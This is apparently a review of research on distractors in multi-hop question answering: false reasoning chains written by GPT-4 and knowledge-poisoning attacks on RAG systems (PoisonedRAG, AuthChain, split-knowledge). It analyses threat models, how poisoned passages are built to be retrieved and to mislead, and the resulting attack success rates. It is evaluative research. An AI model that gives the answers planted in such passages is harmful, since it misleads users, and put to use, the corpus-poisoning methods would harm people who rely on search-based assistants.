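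The retest shows that these models don't simply pick the sentence that shares the most words with the question, but not that they make both hops. Bhuiya and colleagues warn that when a test of this kind produces no drop in performance, it may be unsuited to the model. Their other results support the warning, because Llama-2-13B resisted the altered copies but also answered many questions after they removed the linking passage.

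A large drop would not have been conclusive either because, as Tao and colleagues point out, added noise can make a benchmark harder without making it a better test of whether each hop is necessary. For language models, Bhuiya and colleagues restored the link that AddDoc deliberately breaks and wrote pairs of distractors that together form a complete chain to a wrong answer.

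## False chains of two passages: a test for large language models

AddDoc's altered copies had no link to the rest of the question, and the language models tested on them in 2024 ignored them. Bhuiya and colleagues then tested language models on pairs of distractors that link to each other. A reader who overlooks one detail of the question can follow the first false passage to the second and reach a wrong answer.

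One of their questions is how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games.

| | True chain | False chain |
|---|---|---|
| First hop | The team played its home games at the Androscoggin Bank Colisée | The team played its playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena |
| Second hop | The Colisée has a capacity of 4,000, with 3,677 seated | The Maple Leaf Arena can hold 4,500 spectators |

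Only the word "home" rules out the false chain. That word matters at the first hop, but the sentence that gives the figure of 4,500 mentions neither home games nor playoffs. So to reject 4,500, a reader has to connect the Maple Leaf Arena with the passage about the playoffs and notice that the question asks about home games.

Another question asks who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 vehicular combat game developed by Bally Midway. The game is "Spy Hunter", and the answer is Adam Dawes. The false passages describe "Road Blaster", a 1983 vehicular combat game by Atari, and credit its 2003 remake to a Jonathan Fields. The question's mention of Bally Midway rules out the false chain, but GPT-4 answered "Jonathan Fields".

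### Writing the passages

Bhuiya and colleagues started from SubQA, the HotpotQA questions that Tang and colleagues had split into sub-questions. A program parsed each sub-question, set aside the thing being asked about ("arena"), and looked for a word that modifies something else, such as "home" in "home games". They changed modifiers because replacing the noun often produced nonsense. If the modifier was a name, GPT-4 supplied another name of the same type. Otherwise, RoBERTa generated candidate replacements, and filters removed those that were too similar to the original or too unlikely in the sentence.

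GPT-4 then invented an answer to the changed first sub-question and wrote a passage containing it. It put the same answer into the second sub-question and wrote a passage to answer that too, which is why the Maple Leaf Arena links the two passages. It was instructed to use invented names and not to contradict the gold passages. Each false passage replaced one of the eight ordinary distractors, so the reader still had ten passages.

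### Do the questions still have one answer?

The method produced 547 examples by changing a name and 132 by changing another kind of word. The team inspected 100 of the name examples and found no contradictions. They inspected all 132 of the others and discarded 13 (10%) in which a false passage created a contradiction. Changing a name therefore seems less likely to cause contradictions, although finding none in a sample of 100 can't rule out a rate of up to about 3%.

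A question can also become ambiguous without any contradiction. Hockey teams usually play some of their playoff games at home, so the Maineiacs could have played home games at the Maple Leaf Arena too. The Colisée is still the better answer because a gold passage directly states that the team played its home games there, but the word "playoff" rules out the false chain less clearly than "Atari" does.

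Bhuiya and colleagues also gave 49 of the questions to five people as a multiple-choice test. The participants saw only the relevant sentences from the true and false passages. Their average score was 70.6%. A score based on the group's votes was 84.6%, and at least one person was right on 95.9% of the questions. Two participants reported a contradiction in each of five questions, and the researchers agreed about one of them.

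The team concluded that people have no difficulty with these passages, but the study can't show that, because nobody answered the same questions without the false passages. An average of 70.6% is also low for a test with four or five options where someone has already picked out the relevant sentences. The group score suggests that most of the questions have a recognisable right answer, but it doesn't show how much of the models' drop in performance people would share.

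### Results for the models of 2023 and 2024

Bhuiya and colleagues tested four language models with worked examples that split a question into steps. For comparison, they also trained Longformer, an older type of model, on HotpotQA. The last four columns show the points lost on different subsets of the questions.

| Model | F1, original passages | F1, false passages added | Loss, two false passages | Loss, four | Loss, linked passages | Loss, unlinked |
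|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 45.8 | 33.8 | 11.1 | 14.7 | 15.2 | 7.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 68.1 | 48.4 | 17.7 | 25.3 | 21.1 | 17.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 67.7 | 53.2 | 12.1 | 21.4 | 15.6 | 12.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.2 | 52.7 | 20.6 | 35.4 | 23.8 | 25.2 |
| Longformer | 82.1 | 62.2 | 14.8 | 34.4 | 17.6 | 23.3 |

Exact match also fell, for instance from 63.4% to 39.9% for GPT-3.5, so the lower F1 scores don't just reflect wordier answers. GPT-4, tested on only 250 questions to limit costs, lost 7.2 points with two false passages and 14.1 with four.

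Every model lost more with four false passages than with two, but the two subsets contain different questions. Llama-2-70B fell from 66.1 to 53.9 with two false passages and from 72.7 to 51.3 with four. Most of the difference between these losses comes from the higher starting score on the four-passage subset.

Better prompting helped little. Bhuiya and colleagues tried self-consistency, in which a model answers several times and the most common answer is used. This reduced Llama-2-13B's performance drop from 19.4 to 16.2 points on one subset. A prompt designed to make models ignore irrelevant information helped the 13B model slightly but increased the 70B model's drop.

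### Do lower scores show a failure to combine passages?

In the unlinked version of the test, the false passages come from different changed questions. One might place the Maineiacs' playoff games in one arena, while another gives the capacity of a second arena that no passage connects with the team. The passages never form a complete false chain, yet the three open language models still lost 12 points on average, compared with 17 when the passages were linked. GPT-3.5 lost slightly more with unlinked passages than with linked ones, and Longformer lost clearly more. A complete false chain seems to make the test harder for some models, but most of the loss occurs without one.

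The team also tried false passages written only from second sub-questions, such as several passages on the capacities of irrelevant arenas. These lowered the four language models' scores by 8 to 16 points. AddDoc's copies also lack a link to the first hop but didn't lower language models' scores, so the missing link can't be the whole reason AddDoc failed. GPT-4's passages are also more coherent than AddDoc's copies, such as a description of an IT company under the name of a racetrack, and this may matter as much.

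A model that gives the false chain's answer may still have combined passages correctly. Getting from the Maineiacs to the Maple Leaf Arena and then to 4,500 takes two hops. The model's mistake is failing to check the condition "home". A model that picks a number near the word "spectators" makes no hops but gives the same answer, so F1 can't distinguish the two. Similarly, *CofCA*, a multi-hop dataset from 2025, reports that many of the correct answers it collected came with wrong intermediate steps.

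In a test from October 2026, small open models often overlooked such a condition when they had only the misleading passage, but rarely when the gold passage was beside it. For *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) wrote 959 multiple-choice questions, each with a true passage about the wrong year, place or entity. For example, a question might ask for California's minimum wage in 2015 when the passage gives the 2016 wage. The team tested six open models with up to 32 billion parameters, without extended reasoning, and for each model counted only the questions it could answer from memory. Given the misleading passage alone, the models switched to its answer in 29.3% of cases. In a sample of 200 questions, they identified only 62.4% of such passages as not applying to the question when asked directly. With the gold passage beside the misleading one, they switched to the wrong answer in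 0.9% of cases, counting only questions they had also answered correctly from the gold passage alone. Passages that asserted the false answer for the right year still misled them in 21.0% of cases.

That 0.9% is far below the losses in the false-chain test, although the measures differ. Wang and colleagues used single-hop questions, their misleading passages gave the condition and the wrong answer together, and their models already knew the right answers. In the Maineiacs question, the condition and the wrong answer are in different passages, so the reader has to carry the condition from one to the other. This contrast is the best reason to think the false chains test multi-hop reasoning to some extent, but nobody has run the two tests on the same questions.

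### Invented facts and passages written by a model

The false passages contain invented facts about real subjects. A model that has memorized where the Maineiacs played can reject the Maple Leaf Arena without reading carefully, but this does not help a model that favors the supplied text over its memory. GPT-4's style may also reveal which passages are false, because it used phrases that would be unusual in Wikipedia, such as "thrilling playoff games" and "state-of-the-art facilities". Either clue would make the test easier than it looks. GPT-4 still lost points on passages it had written, but it answered in separate conversations, with no record of what it had invented.

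Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) measured the effects of invented facts and false chains separately in *CRiT-QA*. They had a language model replace the answer to each step of MuSiQue questions with an invented one and rewrite the gold passages to match. They then added false chains, one departing from the true chain at each hop.

| Answer F1 | Original gold passages | Rewritten with invented facts | False chains added |
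|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.0 | 62.0 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.4 | 31.2 | 25.2 |

The invented facts lowered scores by 12 to 16 points, and the false chains by only 5 to 6. Yun and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the difficulty of overriding memorized knowledge. It could also have occurred because the models could no longer rely on memory, since neither exactly matched a single invented answer without passages, or because the rewriting was flawed. The effect of the chains on Gemini is also uncertain. Its F1 in the main results is 53.9 for the same full test, which differs from its other score for the same set-up by almost as much as the chains appear to lower its performance.

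Accuracy also fell as the number of hops increased. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 52.8 on two-hop questions and 36.5 on four-hop ones. But questions with more hops also came with more false chains, so these scores don't show which caused the drop. Yun and colleagues also warn that models might exploit stylistic traces of the language model that wrote the passages.

### How current models do

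In September 2026, Tao and colleagues reran 300 of the 2024 questions, each with two linked false passages, on DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. A language model judged 86.7% to 88.3% of the three models' answers correct. The team did not run the same questions without the false passages, so the exact drop in accuracy is unknown. But the models got only about 12% of the questions wrong, so the false chains can't have lowered accuracy by more than about 12 points on average. Some of the errors are probably due to HotpotQA's faulty and ambiguous reference answers.

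The false passages had a much larger effect when evidence was missing. After Tao and colleagues removed one gold passage, the models answered 44.8% of these questions correctly. They missed 48.9% of the questions they had first answered correctly, compared with 16.6% in the separate sample of ordinary HotpotQA questions. A reader could once answer by naming the only suitable arena in the text, but the false passages add a second. False chains can therefore block shortcuts even when they hardly lower a model's score on the full text.

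Tao and colleagues tested whether harder chains still reduce accuracy, using 73 MuSiQue questions rebuilt with invented entities. In their example, a man's son wrote a manuscript displayed in one museum, and his nephew wrote another displayed elsewhere. Both chains are complete, but only the son's chain gives the right answer to a question about the son's manuscript. Each question kept the same true chain in both versions of the test.

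| Accuracy (%) | True chain only | False chains added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.5 | 16.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 72.6 | 37.0 |
| Average of six earlier models | 58.8 | 19.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 94.5 | 83.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 94.5 | 89.0 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 90.0 | 75.7 |
| Average of three current models | 93.0 | 82.8 |

The current models still lose points, but their loss is about a quarter as large. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, lost half its score, so writing out long reasoning was not enough by itself to prevent a large loss. The current models' average loss of 10 points is only about seven of the 73 questions, and the differences between these models may be due to chance. In the full set of 790 questions, 64% to 70% of these three models' wrong answers exactly matched the end of a false chain, which confirms that the chains misled them.

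Some of the improvement may come from training on similar material. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) describes a training set with distractors that share part of the true chain but lead to a wrong conclusion. The set excludes any distractor that makes the question ambiguous, which the Maineiacs example shows is necessary.

Long documents remain harder. Tao and colleagues spread true and false chains through texts of about 11,000 to 575,000 tokens and tested 16 models at their highest reasoning settings. Claude Opus 5 answered 82.6% of the 216 questions correctly and GPT-5.6 Sol 64.5%, while the other fourteen models scored between 26.1% and 54.5%. The researchers did not test these documents without the false chains, so the scores don't show how much of the difficulty comes from length.

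### Irrelevant passages in RAG

False chains are deliberately difficult, but ordinary retrieval also returns on-topic passages that don't answer the question. *MUDDLE* (2026) summarises earlier findings that the harm a passage does depends on how it relates to the question, and that some off-topic passages can help.

Amiraz and colleagues, whose strong distractors lowered models' scores by 6 to 11 points on single-hop questions, also studied what makes a passage distracting. They had a language model write several types of distracting passage. Passages that presented a wrong answer as uncertain were the most distracting of these on average, and passages that only discussed a related topic were the least.

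One question asks which film has the song "On the Road Again", and the gold passage names "Honeysuckle Rose". A distractor describes the belief that the song first appeared in "Smokey and the Bandit II" as a misconception, but Falcon-3-3B, a small model, still gave that film as its answer. When the distractor covered films with other Willie Nelson songs, the model answered correctly. This fits the finding that false passages written only from second sub-questions did considerable harm by offering possible answers without any chain leading to them.

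Training on strong distractors did not solve this problem. Amiraz and colleagues found that when no passage contained the answer, Llama-3.1-8B reached 32.0% accuracy on Natural Questions after this training, compared with 21.0% after training on ordinary search results. When a passage did contain the answer, its accuracy was slightly lower (59.8% against 62.4%). The model had apparently improved at answering from memory without getting better at finding the right passage.

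Related passages also hurt performance more than unrelated ones on two-hop questions. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) placed distractors between the two gold passages in a multilingual test. F1 fell further when the distractors covered topics similar to that of the first gold passage.

The largest losses reported for reasoning models come from Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) in *Lost in the Noise*. They tested models on MuSiQue questions, adding either 100 random documents from a set based on HotpotQA or the related distractors that MuSiQue supplies.

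| MuSiQue score (%) | No distractors | Random documents | Related distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |

Random text alone lowered the scores of two of these models by 11 points, so irrelevant passages were still a problem for reasoning models in 2025. Lee and colleagues also found that, with distractors, the models were less accurate when they reasoned for longer. The longer reasoning may not have caused the errors, because models tend to write more about difficult questions.

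Gemini's 50-point drop is hard to accept as a general result. The related distractors are part of the normal MuSiQue test, on which the three current models in Tao and colleagues' study averaged 87.4%. Newer models may be much better, but DeepSeek-R1-0528, from the same period as Gemini 2.5 Pro, lost only 13 points. On the false-chain questions, ordinary distractors also seem to have little effect on the current models' accuracy, which was 87.8% with all the passages and 86.4% with one of those distractors removed.

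## False passages planted in the Wikipedia corpus: PoisonedRAG

The distractors in the AddDoc and false-chain tests left the original answer correct, so a careful enough reader could always find it. But an attacker who can add text to the corpus, and who wants the system to give a particular wrong answer, can plant passages that contradict the true ones. This raises the security question of how easily an outsider can control what the model reads.

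*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls planting false passages in a corpus "knowledge poisoning". The attacker plants the text before anyone asks a question, and it can keep affecting answers across many queries and sessions. *PoisonedRAG* presented the first attack of this kind on RAG in 2024, and HotpotQA was one of its three main test sets.

### What the attacker knows, and what a passage has to do

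In *PoisonedRAG*'s threat model, the attacker picks a target question and a false answer to it, such as "Tim Cook" for a question about who runs OpenAI. The attacker can add a few passages to the corpus but can't read the rest of it or access the language model. In the black-box setting the attacker knows nothing about the retriever, and in the white-box setting the attacker has a copy of it. The white-box setting is realistic because many systems use retrievers that anyone can download.

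An attacker could get text into a corpus by editing Wikipedia, publishing web pages that the system's operator later collects, or working for the company whose documents the system searches. The paper cites a conservative estimate from earlier research that malicious edits could reach 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. In the HotpotQA experiments, the team added the passages directly to its own copy of the corpus.

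The threat model favors the attacker by assuming they know the exact wording of the question. Few people will ever ask HotpotQA's question about what the IFFHS voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992, let alone in the same words. Real attackers would probably choose questions that many people ask, and would have to guess the wording.

A poisoned passage has to meet two conditions. The retrieval condition is that the retriever ranks it among the top k passages for the target question, because the model receives only those passages. The generation condition is that the passage leads the model to the false answer, which *PoisonedRAG* checks by giving a model that passage alone. The two conditions can conflict, because a passage that only repeated the question would rank very high but contain no answer, while a persuasive false paragraph might rank too low to be retrieved. The attack therefore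 builds each passage from two parts, one for each condition.

The HotpotQA results confirm that both conditions are necessary. Planted text that met only the retrieval condition filled every place in the model's input, but the model gave the false answer to just 6% of the questions. Text optimised only to make a model produce the false answer never reached the input, and the model gave that answer to 1% of the questions.

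### Five places, five poisoned passages

For the main test, the *PoisonedRAG* team drew 100 HotpotQA questions with short factual answers, in ten batches of ten. For each question, GPT-4 proposed a wrong answer, which the team checked by hand, and wrote five passages supporting it. The corpus held 5,233,329 genuine passages, so during each batch's test only about one passage in 100,000 was false. Contriever, a dense retriever, passed the top five passages to a language model instructed to answer from them or reply "I don't know". Without the attack, this system answered 80% of the questions correctly with Google's PaLM 2 as the language model.

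In the black-box setting, the attack success rate across eight language models ranged from 93% for GPT-4 to 99% for PaLM 2. The other models were GPT-3.5 and several sizes of Llama 2 and Vicuna. In the white-box setting, where the attacker knows the retriever, the rates on HotpotQA were no better, at 91% to 99%, and the retrieval score explains why.

That score is an F1 computed on passages. Precision is the share of the five retrieved passages that are poisoned, and recall is the share of the five poisoned passages that the retriever found. Both are out of five, so precision, recall and F1 are equal. On HotpotQA the score was 1.0 in both settings, so the model's input contained no genuine passages, not even the two gold ones. When Dahal and Xiong later reran the attack with the published passages, all five retrieved passages were poisoned for each of the 100 questions.

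Even a perfect reader would fail this test, because it is told to answer from the passages, every passage supports the same false answer, and nothing in the input contradicts them. The model could resist only by trusting its memory over the text, which the instructions discourage. One question asks what colour people in the Netherlands wear during Oranjegekte or on the national holiday Koningsdag. The answer is orange, which the question practically contains, but the model answered "purple" when given poisoned passages about purple clothing. The 93% to 99% figures therefore show how completely the attacker had replaced the evidence. They can't be compared with the losses in the AddDoc or false-chain tests, where both gold passages stayed in the input.

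The black-box attack succeeded on all 100 HotpotQA questions even when the team planted the same passages in a larger corpus, made up of 21 million pieces of text from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Adding millions of passages about other subjects doesn't lower a poisoned passage's rank, because only the few passages that resemble the question could rank above it.

The damage is also hard to notice from average accuracy alone, because the attack has little effect on questions it doesn't target. In a black-box test with 1,000 untargeted questions from Natural Questions, the retriever returned a poisoned passage for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed.

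### Why unaided false text works so well on HotpotQA

*PoisonedRAG* also tested false passages without the part that helps retrieval. These are ordinary paragraphs that assert the wrong answer, as a mistaken or dishonest web page might. The results differed sharply between datasets.

| False text with no help for retrieval | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO (Bing queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
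| Share of the five places taken | 99% | 48% | 36% |
| Attack success rate | 100% | 69% | 57% |

*Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) repeated this comparison with newly chosen questions and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It also used a stricter rule, counting an attack as successful only if the reply contained the false answer and not the true one. False text alone succeeded on 85% to 90% of HotpotQA questions and 36% to 40% of Natural Questions. Both studies found that HotpotQA is easier to attack, although its corpus is about twice as large.

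The most likely explanation is how HotpotQA's questions are written. Crowd workers were instructed to give the full names of entities, so a question may contain a person, an organisation and a year. Any paragraph that answers it, truthfully or not, will tend to repeat all three, and hardly any other paragraph in the corpus will. But full names may not explain the whole difference, because the questions in Natural Questions, which people typed into Google, often name their subject too. One example asks who wrote the theme song for "Mission: Impossible".

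If poisoned passages are retrieved because of distinctive names, rewording a question should matter little, since a paraphrase keeps the names. *PoisonedRAG*'s results fit this prediction. GPT-4 rephrased the target questions after the team had written the passages, which this time included the text added to aid retrieval. The poisoned passages still filled every retrieval slot on HotpotQA, while their share fell from 96% to 83% on Natural Questions and from 89% to 70% on MS MARCO.

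*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 attacks on five datasets. Two of these, SQuAD and BoolQ, used HotpotQA's corpus with about 10,000 to 21,000 extra passages. Crowd workers wrote SQuAD's questions while looking at a Wikipedia passage, whereas BoolQ's are yes/no questions that people asked on their own. For one of the attacks, the retrieval score was 1.00 on HotpotQA, 0.97 on SQuAD and 0.78 on BoolQ. With almost the same corpus, the crowd workers' questions were easier to target, whether or not they needed two hops. But with *PoisonedRAG*'s own passages, the scores for SQuAD and BoolQ were nearly identical (0.95 and 0.96), perhaps because the text added to help retrieval was already enough for both.

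The attack's success also depends on the retriever. Chen and colleagues tested their own attack with three dense retrievers and measured how many poisoned passages reached the top five. On HotpotQA, the shares were 98% with Contriever, 86% with ANCE and 52% with DPR. The corresponding shares on Natural Questions, calculated from their averages over both datasets, were 73%, 76% and 33%. HotpotQA was the easier target with all three, but the complete takeover in the original test depended partly on using Contriever.

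None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the names. The studies didn't include a direct test, which would plant unaided false text for HotpotQA questions rewritten with vaguer descriptions. The genuine passages for a two-hop question are also weak competitors to the false text, which could contribute to the result.

### A false answer in one hop

The Schmeichel question shows this, since its genuine evidence is split between two passages. The poisoned passage in *PoisonedRAG*'s example gives the father's name, the vote, the year and a false title in a single sentence. It matches the whole question, while a genuine passage may match only half of it. The retriever doesn't have to find a separate passage about the father, whom the question doesn't name, and the reader doesn't have to combine two passages.

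The false title is "World's Best Defender", which Jiang and Bansal's program had also produced for its altered copy in 2019. That AddDoc copy gave the title to someone else, so a model that followed the chain could reject it. The poisoned passage gives it to Peter Schmeichel, so a model that follows the chain arrives at the false answer. A planted passage that states the final answer turns a two-hop question into a one-hop question. High attack success rates on HotpotQA are therefore poor evidence of how well multi-hop reasoning withstands attack, even though papers often choose the dataset to represent multi-hop questions.

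Dahal and Xiong tested how many poisoned passages the attack needs. For each of 100 HotpotQA questions, they planted either one or five of *PoisonedRAG*'s published passages. Their main reader was Llama-3-8B, a small open model from 2024. For every question, they recorded the answers from the clean and poisoned corpora, both with and without a defence. They then removed the poisoned passages from the input, without replacing them, and asked again. Finally, they gave the model each poisoned passage by itself.

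With five planted passages, the attacker's answer appeared in 96 replies, and for all 96 questions at least one of the passages was enough to produce it when the model read nothing else. With one planted passage, the answer appeared in 60 replies, and the passage was enough by itself for 57 of them. The pattern was the same for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters (95 of 95 with five passages and 54 of 57 with one). The main effect of planting five passages is therefore to take places that true passages would otherwise fill, rather than to combine their evidence. A single passage is less effective when it has to compete with genuine ones, as the drop from 96 to 60 indicates.

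### When the false answer depends on a true passage

Dahal and Xiong also designed an attack, called split-knowledge, that does need two hops. The planted passage contains only part of the false chain, and a genuine passage already in the corpus supplies the rest. For the question about Sachin Warrier's former employer, the planted passage might say that Tata Consultancy Services has its headquarters in Delhi, without mentioning Warrier. A model would have to take the employer from the genuine passage and the city from the false one.

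They tried this on 311 HotpotQA candidates. Whenever the attacker's answer appeared, they asked the question again without the genuine passage, without the poisoned one, and without either, keeping the other retrieved passages in place. They counted a case as strict only if the false answer appeared with both passages present and in none of the other three versions.

| Retriever and reader | Attacker's answer, clean corpus | Attacker's answer, poisoned corpus | Poisoned passage enough alone | Strict cases |
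|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, Llama-3-8B | 10 | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| BGE, Llama-3-8B | 8 | 18 | 12 | 2 |
| Contriever, Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 18 | 14 | 0 |

At most 7 of 311 attempts, or 2%, worked by combining a true passage with a false one. Retrieval is part of the reason, since with Contriever the two passages reached the input together for only 149 of the candidates. The attacker faces the same difficulty as an ordinary question-answering system in the full-wiki setting, because a passage about the second hop need not share many words with the question. Even among those 149, though, such successes make up only about 5%, so retrieval doesn't fully explain the low rate.

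In most of the successful attacks, the poisoned passage produced the false answer by itself, although Dahal and Xiong had designed it to be insufficient. HotpotQA's reasoning shortcuts could explain this, since they let models answer correctly from half the evidence and might let them accept a false answer the same way. For example, a model that sees only one company's headquarters can answer "Delhi" without knowing who employed Warrier.

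These results come from a single search per question and from Llama models released in 2024, so they don't show that such attacks are harmless in general. A system that searched again, using the name of the employer it had just found, would be more likely to retrieve the false passage about the company. Bhuiya and colleagues misled models of the same generation by putting both halves of their false chains directly into the input.

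### What the attack success rate leaves out

Dahal and Xiong's records make it possible to look behind the attack success rate for the same 100 questions.

| Llama-3-8B on HotpotQA, number of replies out of 100 | Clean corpus | One poisoned passage | Five poisoned passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the attacker's answer | 17 | 60 | 96 |
| Contains it, but did not with the clean corpus | | 46 | 79 |
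| Endorses it, according to a language model | | 35 | 77 |
| The language model was uncertain | | 9 | 10 |
| Exactly matches the correct answer | 16 | 9 | 1 |

In the first row, the attacker's answer appeared in 17 replies before anyone had planted a passage, compared with only 2 on Natural Questions. HotpotQA's comparison questions probably account for much of the difference. For example, one target question is which of two writers, Henry Roth or Robert Erskine Childers, was from England, and the attacker's answer is Roth. A reply in full sentences is likely to mention both men, whichever is given as the answer.

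Studies correct for this in different ways. Dahal and Xiong counted only newly induced answers, which left 46 and 79. Zhang and colleagues kept only questions for which the clean system didn't give the attacker's answer. Chen and colleagues left out yes/no questions and rejected any reply that also contained the true answer.

Searching for the attacker's words also causes errors. On one Natural Questions item, GPT-4 attributed the music of "The Phantom of the Opera" to John Williams "in an alternate universe" and then correctly named Andrew Lloyd Webber, but the search counted this as a successful attack. On another, the search missed a success because the attacker's answer was "2" and the model had written "two". The *PoisonedRAG* team checked the method by reading the replies themselves, and their success rates differed from the search's by at most 8 points. But they checked only Natural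 Questions with five poisoned passages per question, where most inputs held little or no true text. A model may be more likely to mention both answers when its passages disagree. On HotpotQA with one poisoned passage, the search counts 16 more successes than the judge, even if all the uncertain replies are added to the judge's count.

The judge is also imperfect. In a blinded check, its verdicts on endorsement matched people's for 64 of 69 replies, and it gave no definite verdict on another 26. The exact number of endorsed answers is therefore uncertain, but the word search clearly overstates it when true and false passages are mixed.

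The last row of the table only roughly shows how many correct answers were lost, because Llama-3-8B often replied in sentences that couldn't exactly match a short reference answer. Zhang and colleagues measured this better by having a language model judge whether answers were correct. They used GPT-4o-mini as the reader and also varied how much true text the corpus contained.

| HotpotQA, PoisonedRAG's black-box attack | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Attacker's answer |
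|---|---|---|---|
| Original corpus | 92% | 13% | 81% |
| Five true passages added per question | 99% | 64% | 20% |
| Thirty true passages added per question | 99% | 88% | 5% |

In the original corpus, the attack success rate describes the damage well, because the attacker's answer replaced nearly every correct answer that was lost. With five true passages added, accuracy fell by 35 points while the attack success rate was 20%, so at least 15 points of the drop came from wrong answers other than the attacker's. The attack success rate therefore becomes less informative as true and false evidence come closer to balance.

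The last two rows are also uncertain evidence that a rich corpus protects a system, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the added passages specifically to support the right answers, and Zhang and colleagues gave them the same kind of retrieval help that the poisoned passages had. An ordinary corpus doesn't contain true text prepared for the question an attacker has picked.

### The same hundred questions

Four studies have run the black-box attack on HotpotQA with five passages planted and five retrieved.

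| Study | Questions | Reader | What counts as success | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PoisonedRAG* | Its own 100 | Eight models | False answer appears | 93–99% |
| Zhang and colleagues | A new 100 | GPT-4o-mini | Judged to match the false answer | 81% |
| Chen and colleagues | A new 100 | Three open models | False answer appears, true one doesn't | 89–91% |
| Dahal and Xiong | PoisonedRAG's 100 | Llama-3-8B | False answer appears | 96% |

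The attack clearly works on more than one set of questions and under stricter scoring. The lowest success rate, 81%, is probably due partly to the model that wrote the passages. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, while the original team used GPT-4. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, passages written by GPT-4.1 raised the success rate from 62% to 84% with the same reader.

Small differences between papers mean much less. With 100 questions, a measured rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate from about 50% to 69%. Reusing the published questions and passages makes results easier to compare but doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because every paper that uses the set inherits its peculiarities, such as the 17 replies that contain the attacker's answer without an attack. The published passages also all come from GPT-4, so a defence might learn to recognise that model's style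 and fail on passages from another source.

Papers that use their own questions avoid this but are harder to compare, as Zhang and colleagues complain. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used 500 questions per dataset. On Natural Questions with Llama-3-8B, the same black-box attack succeeded 72.6% of the time, which fell to about a third when a second model reordered the retrieved passages. Dahal and Xiong found the attacker's answer in 92% of replies with the same dataset and reader model. Both numbers are correct, but someone who compared them without the details might conclude that one system was much safer.

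These studies don't cover the strongest models of 2026. The most recent evidence on whether more capable models resist poisoned passages better comes from Zhang and colleagues in 2025, who tested ten models on Natural Questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was markedly more resistant than the other nine. But GPT-4.1 gave the attacker's answer as often as the much smaller GPT-4o-mini (84%) when both read passages that GPT-4.1 had written. On HotpotQA, where poisoned passages fill the whole input, a newer model could do better only by relying on memory or refusing to answer. Testing whether it can tell true passages from false ones would require including some true passages in the input.

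## One false passage among true ones

Misleading a model with one planted passage is harder than with five, because the other four passages are genuine and the model may also have learned the answer in training. The result is also more informative, because a model that gives the false answer may do so despite true evidence in the other passages, which reveals something about how it handles conflicting text.

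*One Shot Dominance* (2025), which introduced a single-document attack called AuthChain, gives an example of how a simpler attack can fail. Several retrieved documents name Kosovo as the answer, which matches the model's internal knowledge. A planted document that only replaces Kosovo with Nagorno-Karabakh contradicts both.

However, a false passage rarely competes with four useful true ones, because a retriever set to return five passages does so even when the corpus holds fewer that are useful. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to check the top five passages for 50 questions from Natural Questions, with no attack under way. Most questions had fewer than three relevant passages, and only a few had four. On HotpotQA, support for the correct answer is probably weaker still, because the evidence is split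 between two gold passages and few other opening paragraphs repeat it.

### AuthChain

An AuthChain document covers every element of the question, connects them to the false answer, and makes that answer look recent and officially endorsed. The test used *PoisonedRAG*'s 100 HotpotQA questions, the original corpus and the Contriever retriever, with five retrieved passages per question. An attack counted as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the reply. The table also shows results for a single PoisonedRAG passage and for each half of the AuthChain document alone.

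| Attack success rate on HotpotQA (%) | PoisonedRAG, one passage | Covers the whole question | Appears authoritative | AuthChain (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69 | 79 | 82 | 90 |
| GPT-4 | 49 | 62 | 66 | 86 |
| GPT-4o | 54 | 71 | 78 | 88 |
| Llama-3-8B | 62 | 71 | 78 | 85 |
| Llama-3-70B | 60 | 75 | 80 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63 | 77 | 80 | 87 |
| Average | 59.5 | 72.5 | 77.3 | 87.0 |

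The retriever found the planted document for at least 98% of the questions in every column, so the differences come from how the models responded to the text. The larger Llama model was no more resistant than the smaller one.

Rewording the questions did not protect against AuthChain, which still succeeded on 86% to 91% of them. Three rounds of dialogue on the topic before the question lowered AuthChain's success rate with GPT-3.5 from 90% to 61%, and PoisonedRAG's from 69% to 27%. *One Shot Dominance* suggests that the dialogue may have supplied evidence for the correct answer.

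AuthChain's 87% is probably too high, because it counts responses that mention the false answer even when they don't endorse it. For one PoisonedRAG passage and Llama-3-8B, the 62% in the table is close to the 60 mentions that Dahal and Xiong counted on the same 100 questions, but their judge found only 35 endorsements.

### Memory and conflicting documents

To test whether a model that already knows the answer can resist false documents, the AuthChain team drew 600 HotpotQA questions and kept the 118 that GPT-3.5 answered correctly without documents. They assumed that GPT-4 and GPT-4o knew these answers too. They replaced the correct answer in genuine documents with a wrong one, then made a second version of each altered document with added signs of authority. They mixed in genuine documents until half, two thirds or three quarters of the documents supported the correct answer.

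| Attack success rate (%) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain false document, half of documents true | 37.6 | 41.1 | 17.9 |
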